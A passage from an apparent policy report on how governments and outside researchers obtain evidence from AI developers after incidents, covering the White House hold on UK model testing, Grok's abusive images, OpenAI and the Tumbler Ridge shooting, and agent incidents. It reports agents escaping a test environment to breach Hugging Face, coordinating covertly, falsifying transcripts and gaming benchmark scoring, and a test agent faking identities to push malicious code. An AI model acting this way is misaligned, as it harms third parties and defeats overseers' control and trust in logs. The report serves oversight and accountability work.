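The next launches came three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

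The number of models the companies held back is less clear. Anthropic certainly withheld Mythos 5.1, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. The only evidence about OpenAI is the request, and nobody has shown that OpenAI refused to give the institute GPT-6 Sol or Luna. Each company declined to comment to at least one outlet.

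A senior administration official gave Politico two quite different reasons. One was that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were safe before partners received the models, which Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since American agencies could use a head start to patch their own systems. An official worried about leaks could also have pointed to the UK institute's August incident, although the reported remarks do not mention it.

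The other reason was nationality: "Because they're American companies". If that reason entitles Washington to inspect an American company's model first, it could easily be extended to the company's logs, training records and engineers after an accident.

The official also described the arrangement as "our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier. Perhaps American testers had already finished with that model, so the policy held and Britain went second. That order would be tolerable if there were always enough time between the end of the American review and the launch, but when the timetable is tight, the institute may not get access until after the public does.

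Without early access, the institute could still have tested open-weight models, which anyone can download without asking permission. But it had found that on hacking tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. British officials relying on those tests would therefore have seen the capabilities that closed models had reached the previous winter or spring.

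### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. He credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

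*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that American developers can now share models early with Britain "without running afoul" of the Trump administration. Whether to do so is again up to the companies, as it was in August. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the public confirmation came from the British side.

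Accounts of what Washington had done also differ. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, and that the reversal also restored access to Google DeepMind's models. Politico described a request and named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference matters for any future clause because a company can refuse a request. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the party to its memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google is an American company that the White House could order or ask to stop sharing.

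The hold lasted 17 days if counted from Politico's story to the Telegraph's, or 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The institute has since had OpenAI's newest models. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* on 2 December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. This does not show whether the institute had the models before their release.

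The law has changed less than the diplomacy. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September, the day before Politico's story, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still identified ten gaps in the British approach, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a developer.

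### If one of these models had failed in Britain

If an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 had wiped a British water company's maintenance records on 30 September, the UK institute could have asked Anthropic to cooperate but could not have required it to.

Some of the evidence would have been available without Anthropic's help. The water company would have had records of what it told the agent to do, what permissions the agent had and what the agent deleted. The institute could also have bought access to Opus 5.5 like any other customer and rerun the task, but only on the version Anthropic was selling that day, with all the safeguards on.

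The lack of pre-release tests would have hampered the investigation at this point. If the institute had examined Opus 5.5 before launch, it would have had its own measurements of how often the model's agents exceed their instructions, and it could have checked whether the wiped records fitted the pattern. It would also have had contacts at Anthropic who were used to answering questions about the model. Early access is also some of the best preparation for investigating accidents, though people usually discuss it as a way to prevent them.

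The institute would have depended on Anthropic's goodwill for everything else, including the exact model version, the reasoning trace, the filter logs and an engineer to explain them. Anthropic might well have helped, since it had shared classifier scores with government testers in 2025 and would have wanted to reassure its British customers. But the two sides would have had to agree terms on personal data, confidentiality and publication from scratch while the default 30-day deletion period was running.

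The institute would have been in much the same position if the model had been GPT-6 Sol instead of Opus 5.5, unless OpenAI and the government had by then set up the information-sharing programme that their memorandum only raises as a possibility. With a Google model, the institute could at least have cited "priority technical access" in a document signed by a secretary of state and Google DeepMind's chief executive. Refusing access would have been embarrassing for Google but not a breach of contract. Ministers could hardly have offered government business as an incentive, because the memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competitions for contracts.

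According to Butcher, Narayan's October plans include amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty on companies that run critical national infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Had these been in force, the water company might have had to tell the government about the deleted records, if the deletion counted as a security breach. The duty would not have applied to Anthropic.

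Mythos 5.1 is the hardest case because only American organisations had it in September, but an agent can do damage across a border. If an American customer's agent had broken into a server in Manchester, the institute could not even have bought access to the model the agent ran on. Anthropic would have had to weigh a British request for help against a White House request to keep new models from the same people. Washington might have made an exception in an emergency, but no published term provides for one.

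A binding contract would have made it easier for Anthropic to turn down an informal request from the White House, because complying would have meant breaking the contract. Anthropic would still have had to obey a legal order like the June restrictions, whatever it had signed with the UK.

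## Failures of deployed models: Grok and ChatGPT in early 2026

The British and American agreements mostly cover models not yet released to the public. In early 2026, two products already used by millions of people, Grok and ChatGPT, failed, and governments had to get answers from the companies in other ways. Neither failure was a control incident, because Grok followed its users' instructions and the ChatGPT dispute was over a decision by OpenAI's staff.

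### Grok's images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could make Grok undress real people in photographs by typing a few words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that the chatbot produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which then circulated on X. Users did not need a sophisticated jailbreak, so a tester who tried this could probably have found the fault in an afternoon.

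Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to take such content down quickly. On 26 January the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened an investigation on 3 February into whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and built in enough safeguards.

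Ofcom (2026) explained in a February update that its investigation covers X but not xAI because of the Act's limited scope. The Act applies to services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography falls outside it. Ofcom could therefore examine how Grok's images spread on X, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could only investigate whether that service kept children away from pornography, and it was still demanding answers from xAI about this.

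Ofcom had power over these images only because X had built Grok into a large social network. If xAI had offered Grok only as a separate app, the ICO would have been the only British regulator in the case that could ask how the model came to make them.

The official statements on the case do not describe either AI institute as taking part. Ofcom's update names the ICO and the European Commission as fellow investigators. xAI did not sign its agreement with the US institute until May and has no published memorandum with Britain. An earlier agreement might not have helped much, since the US institute concentrates on national security.

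### What the regulators could demand

On 8 January, 18 days before it opened its case, the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, an order neither AI institute could have given. According to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*, it extended an order from the previous year about X's algorithms and illegal content, which presumably made it quicker to issue. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as a preventive step to ensure that the documents still exist if the Commission needs them.

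Once the case was open, the Commission could request more information, conduct interviews and inspections, and impose interim measures if X did not change its service enough. IT-Online also reports that opening the case suspended the national regulators' own DSA powers over the same suspected breaches. The Commission therefore leads the investigation for the whole EU, and the Irish regulator takes part because X has its EU base in Ireland. In Britain, Ofcom and the ICO each have their own case about the same chatbot.

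The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission is also investigating whether X had to send it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. Such a report would show investigators what the company expected. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission disagrees, platforms will be able to leave an AI system out of their risk reports by treating it as a separate service.

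Ofcom sent X its first legally binding information requests the week after it opened the investigation, and more followed. Companies must answer accurately, completely and on time, or face fines. These fines can be modest. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for ignoring an information request, compared with £700,000 for having no age checks.

Ofcom's staff also gathered their own evidence. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records a plan for Ofcom researchers to test both products in February and March from accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. This resembles the institutes' testing, except that the testers see only what an ordinary user sees. In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, Ofcom estimated that about 20 staff in seven areas of its work would have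 to search their files for records on Grok and X, which gives a rough idea of how many people were involved. None of this required X to lend engineers, although the Commission could choose to interview them.

### Eleven months later

X changed Grok quickly, telling the public by 15 January that the Grok account could no longer create intimate images of people. Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix* describes a block on editing images of real people and a geographical block on generating pictures of people in bikinis or underwear. On 26 January a Commission official told reporters that these measures had not convinced the Commission, according to BHRRC's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters had found Grok still made sexualised images of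 people, even when the user said the subject had not consented.

The formal cases have moved much more slowly. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and the related reporting and complaints duties. It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, but X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside its assessment of the child-protection duties without making a finding. This was the only fault Ofcom had publicly identified after nine months, and according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it was not directly related to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out its evidence and invite X to respond. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

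The Commission had not decided its case by 3 December either. Its order to keep the Grok documents expires at the end of the month unless the Commission extends it. A DSA fine can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Part of the delay comes from the company's right to see the case against it and answer. Ofcom also lacks a quick way to stop harm in the meantime, because it has to ask a court before it can cut off a platform's payments or have it blocked. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggested that Parliament consider a power to order interim action in urgent cases.

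The public has learned little about what X handed over. Ofcom refused a request to release records of its first contact with X about Grok and to say whether X had submitted its risk assessment for illegal content. *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom's reply of 4 February, cites section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, which forbids Ofcom to disclose what it learns about a business through this kind of regulation unless the business consents or one of several other statutory conditions applies. The ban is otherwise absolute, so Ofcom cannot weigh the public interest. Terms drafted in advance could use the consent exception by having a developer agree to disclosure before an incident, when it has less to lose by agreeing.

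Ofcom and the Commission are more independent of X than the institutes are of the developers they test, because they do not need X's goodwill to get evidence. Both regulators are still exposed to politics, as the UK institute was in September. Vergnolle describes the US administration putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back DSA enforcement.

### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

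O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the ban in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. After an automated system flagged the account in June 2025, human reviewers assessed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They shut the account down but did not report it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026) adds the Wall Street Journal's finding that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the Canadian police.

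After the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI also found that she had used a second account despite its ban, and that its system for catching returning offenders had missed it. OpenAI passed this account to the police. Investigators might not have known about the account if the company had not searched its own records.

O'Leary's letter explains a decision by OpenAI's staff. It does not describe what the user wrote or how ChatGPT replied, which is understandable during a police investigation. An investigator would need the conversations to find out whether ChatGPT had tried to calm the user down or had encouraged her.

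### Terms agreed under pressure

Canada's government negotiated OpenAI's cooperation in stages after the shooting. Solomon summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa after the Journal's report, and he and other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. They were disappointed that the company had offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*.

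In a letter two days later, O'Leary offered more. OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning offenders, and work with the Canadian government on its rules for reporting users. It had already relaxed those rules so that reviewers could report a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, the company would have reported the account it banned in June.

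OpenAI had been changing these rules for several months before it wrote the letter. It could have used the new version to review accounts it had already banned, but O'Leary does not say that it did. Particle News' *Altman to apologize to Tumbler Ridge as Canada presses OpenAI* reports that the company pledged such retroactive reviews after a further meeting with Solomon. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that in that meeting, a video call in early March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed to a direct contact point with the national police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

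Solomon then wanted experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body in his own department, to fully assess OpenAI's new safety protocols. Particle News reported him as saying that OpenAI had agreed to this and to involving Canadian specialists in mental health, law and privacy. On 10 April he announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), carrying a Canadian Press story). OpenAI did not mention the institute in its letter of 26 February, so the evidence for this access comes mainly from the minister.

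"Protocols" presumably means the company's rules for detecting dangerous users and deciding when to call the police. The institute can read these rules and judge whether they are sensible, but not whether the reviewers followed them in June 2025. For that it would need the flagged messages, the reviewers' notes and the discussion among the employees who considered alerting the police. Solomon did not mention any of that material in his reported remarks. The government did say it would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and provide technical advice, which is closer to the testing that the British and American institutes do.

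There is a good argument for examining companies' user safety policies first. Privacy experts quoted in *OpenAI faces pressure after Canadian shooting* (2026) asked for full disclosure of these policies and how companies enforce them, rather than the government simply making companies monitor private conversations and report them to the police. An institute can read the policies without reading users' conversations, though checking enforcement would require at least a sample of real cases.

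Solomon promised that "we will get accountability", but he could have meant a public report or a confidential one that informs new legislation. OpenAI promised to work on transparency about its reports to the police. Neither statement makes clear whether OpenAI may read the institute's report in draft or ask for parts to stay secret.

The institute's independence is also a weak point, because it answers to a minister who had told OpenAI's representatives to "protect our children or the hammer comes down". The institute is therefore unlikely to be lenient with the company, but its report would embarrass the minister if it cleared OpenAI or found fault with the measures he had negotiated.

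OpenAI's agreements with the US and UK institutes were of little use in Ottawa, where the ministers wanted to know why nobody had called the police. Attention from several ministers and the national press after eight deaths moved OpenAI to act, but the Canadian institute's access still took about two months to arrange. A company whose agent had escaped a test environment without hurting anyone would face much less pressure to open its files.

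## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Eight days after publicly admitting this, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done. No government body arranged the visit, and the researchers had no legal powers. But they published the terms they worked under, so their inquiry is a rare example of the terms a frontier developer will accept after its own models fail.

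### The breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. These agents reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and what OpenAI calls limited internal data.

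The outside researchers estimate that about 95% of these agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI had not deployed. Only a few staff used the prototype, and OpenAI says it never intended to release it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use only with the filters on.

The US institute's known terms with OpenAI are built around a model's public release, so they don't clearly cover a prototype with no planned release. But control incidents like this breach can happen in testing.

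### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, writing that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published five weeks later, gave a less flattering chronology.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents posting on a message board and getting internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later heavy agent traffic took the internal server down, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. It now concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

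Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look at its agents again, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have been sure of the connection between the agents and the breach from its own records alone.

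OpenAI's lawyers then brought in outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike. American companies often hire forensic experts through lawyers so they can later claim legal privilege over the work. OpenAI writes that CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI published its own account of them, not CrowdStrike's. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the review.

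### The terms for the outside researchers

The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Greenblatt took part as METR's contractor. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out what they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July.

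OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI had investigated properly. It also excluded the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

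The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. The team started with about 80 transcripts, each a full record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and had about 285 by the end of the visit. Late on the last day, it also received the main message board, which had 1.2 million entries. The researchers found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and a larger check by OpenAI put the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it gave them about 1,200 transcripts that partly overlapped with the first set. By then they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

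The extra visits changed the findings, because the researchers learned only on the third that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. In a two-day inquiry, they would have relied on those transcripts without knowing this.

Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and staff retrieved it. They spoke in some depth with nine unnamed OpenAI researchers, and one employee helped them check 18.8 million other entries on the server for hidden messages. OpenAI had preserved the research prototype, the most important piece of evidence, but had encrypted it and taken it out of use, so nobody outside the company could test it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either.

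METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Buying the same amount of computing for six days of work would use about 4% of the US institute's annual budget. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute and lifted the filters that had at first blocked analysis of hacking records. Without these changes, an investigator could have the logs but be unable to use OpenAI's models to read them.

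The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked samples by hand. Sol had taken part in the attack. The agents doing the analysis made errors that the team missed for some time, and they tended to judge the agents in the transcripts charitably. Wijk and colleagues write that they never caught Sol lying to them but cannot rule it out.

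OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a high-level description of the scope and terms. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the researchers made changes in response. OpenAI and the researchers exchanged drafts from 1 August until OpenAI sent its last redactions and edits on 24 August. To protect its intellectual property, the company limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and cut some detail about how it had trained and used the prototype. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a visible note, and they stated that it had not.

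METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the team knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. The team writes that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions. The government institutes also depend on good relations with AI companies, so they face the same pressure.

### What the two reports found

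Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task to get information for the others. The researchers also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

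OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the researchers' is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July 2026, and the response | 26 June to 13 July, nearly all of it from 7 July |
| Role of training | Covered | Outside the scope |
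| Missed warnings | Covered | Outside the scope |
| Aim of the attack | Finding answers to the test | Mainly learning how the test was scored |
| Falsified records | No attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contain false entries |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The researchers, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

The only evidence about the prototype's training is OpenAI's own account, which is damaging to the company. OpenAI found that the prototype had sometimes been rewarded in training for exploiting its surroundings when the proper tools failed, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved, which fits the researchers' conclusion that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating.

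The disagreement about motive affects which precautions would help. If the agents were after answers, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by keeping answers off the internet. If they mostly wanted to know how the scoring worked, hiding the answers would do much less. Wijk and colleagues, who drew on the agents' reasoning, noted that many agents had already concluded their task was impossible, so an honest solution would have been little use to them.

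The conflict over falsified records is more serious for an investigator because it concerns whether the logs can be trusted at all. The researchers found transcripts in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Every case they caught was a small and fairly obvious test. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only the attempts it had reviewed itself. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so nobody reconciled the two accounts, which came out on the same day.

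No outside party has checked OpenAI's most reassuring claims either. The company says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, and that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the attack. The researchers thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they had no mandate to test this.

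The researchers could not settle some questions even within the agreed scope. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and the researchers do not know why. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new server. OpenAI told them that the gap left out no critical steps. OpenAI also writes that it preserved the old server's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist. The copy of the later message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter the board. The researchers think tampering is unlikely but cannot exclude it.

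### What governments knew

Hugging Face went to the authorities before OpenAI knew its agent was responsible. Hugging Face wrote in its 16 July announcement that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done until after the FBI had heard about the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

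In its own account of the response, OpenAI describes contacting Hugging Face and the maker of the server software, but not any government agency. By 23 July the White House was "monitoring" the incident, as reported by Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The FBI declined to comment the same day, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

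On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from Altman in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They asked why OpenAI had failed to detect and stop the attack in real time. They also raised the problem that safety filters can keep defenders from using AI models for forensic work. In August five Democratic senators complained that the administration had been too passive about the breach, the news site CyberScoop reported. Chris Painter, president of the private evaluator METR, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September, so at least some of what senators learned came from METR.

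According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, and other state attorneys general also made requests. The subpoena was the strongest official demand. Section 8 covers how California and the EU handled the incident under their own laws.

No government body is publicly known to have had access like METR's. OpenAI quoted the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol when it disclosed the breach, and it had a testing agreement with the US institute. But neither institute appears in OpenAI's account of its response or in the researchers' description of their visits. A subpoena could in principle give access to much more than the researchers had, including training records and internal messages, but it would not by itself provide nine engineers willing to explain that material.

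### Was the scope too narrow?

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* aimed their criticism "entirely at OpenAI" for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral third party to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. They thought that if companies would not agree to this, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

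METR's own standard supports part of this criticism. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI it got the interviews and most of the transcripts, but it could not run the main model and had no mandate to look at training. An investigator would need those last two things most to explain why the agents behaved as they did, rather than just what they did.

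eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the agents' traces and for $100 million, mostly to fund cyber defence. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when the article was published. Publishing the traces would first require removing passwords and details of exploitable flaws, which is possible but slow with records this long.

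In their reply, the researchers call the exercise an excellent precedent and mostly compare it with what would otherwise have happened. They had staff, data and computing power within days, while OpenAI was still investigating, and they think it very valuable to bring outsiders in that early. OpenAI also gave them more time and data than it had first agreed to. On 3 August they asked for a broader set of records, which OpenAI at first decided not to provide because collecting everything would take substantial extra time. It supplied most of what they wanted less than two weeks later.

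That reply is stronger on speed and data than on scope. OpenAI's generosity with transcripts made the answers to the seven questions more reliable, but it did not widen the list of questions. The clearest example of this limit is the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. An investigator appointed by anyone else would have asked about them early on, and the only published account of them is OpenAI's own. OpenAI deserves some credit for including them, since the researchers had no power to raise them.

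### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic has promised similar access for outside investigators. It was already working with METR, which published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model. METR had therefore examined Opus 5.5 before release, although Anthropic had reportedly declined to submit it to the UK institute. On 20 October, METR also published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report.

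Anthropic's promise of "similar" access could mean several things. On 31 July, the access OpenAI gave amounted to two days and 285 transcripts covering about a third of the attack. By 16 August, it was six days and nearly all of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic could keep its promise by matching either, and it could also choose the dates and questions, as OpenAI did. The promise is more useful as evidence that OpenAI's decision has not deterred its main competitor. That was one of the researchers' worries when they wrote their report.

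### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

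Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator the company invited in, and a company can enforce such a rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. Deciding which happened here would require the messages and the exact policy. There is also no public basis for linking the dismissals to the Hugging Face inquiry, since METR did not name the nine people it interviewed.

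METR continued to work on OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which reported gaps in how the company monitored its own agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, had deep access for three weeks, compared with the six days allowed for the breach investigation. OpenAI was evidently willing to give METR access and let it publish criticism. The dispute with Korbak was about which employees could share what information with METR, and how.

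The terms that Wijk and colleagues describe cover what the visitors could see and publish, but include no promise to the employees who answered their questions. This probably mattered little during the visits, because OpenAI had set up the meetings and its researchers could assume they had permission to talk. An employee who remembered something afterward, or thought a colleague's answer was misleading, would take a much greater risk by sending the visitors a message two weeks later.

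Confidentiality rules can't easily separate helpful disclosures from harmful ones by their content. OpenAI redacted details of how it had trained and used the prototype, so the researchers must have learned things the company considered sensitive. An engineer who explained those details in a meeting was helping an approved inquiry, but could be dismissed for sending the same explanation from a private account.

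Staff therefore need to know beforehand which investigators they may talk to, on what subjects and through which channels, and whether that permission lasts after the visit. They also need someone other than their employer to turn to if the company later decides they went too far. Without these protections, a cautious engineer will pass every question to the legal department, and the investigator will get the company's answer instead of the engineer's own.

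## The UK institute's own test incident

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach, the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the institute had set the task, connected the agents to the internet and run them on its own machines. Ministers would normally ask the institute to investigate a failed model, but in this case it had also operated the failed test.

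### The test and the attack

The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It asked agents to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it. Unlike the agents in OpenAI's incident, they did not have to escape from anything to reach the internet.

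Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos 5 agent took most of them. It had failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and concluded that the target network took software from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It then picked a project there that belonged to a developer with no connection to the test.

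The agent proposed a malicious code change to the project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

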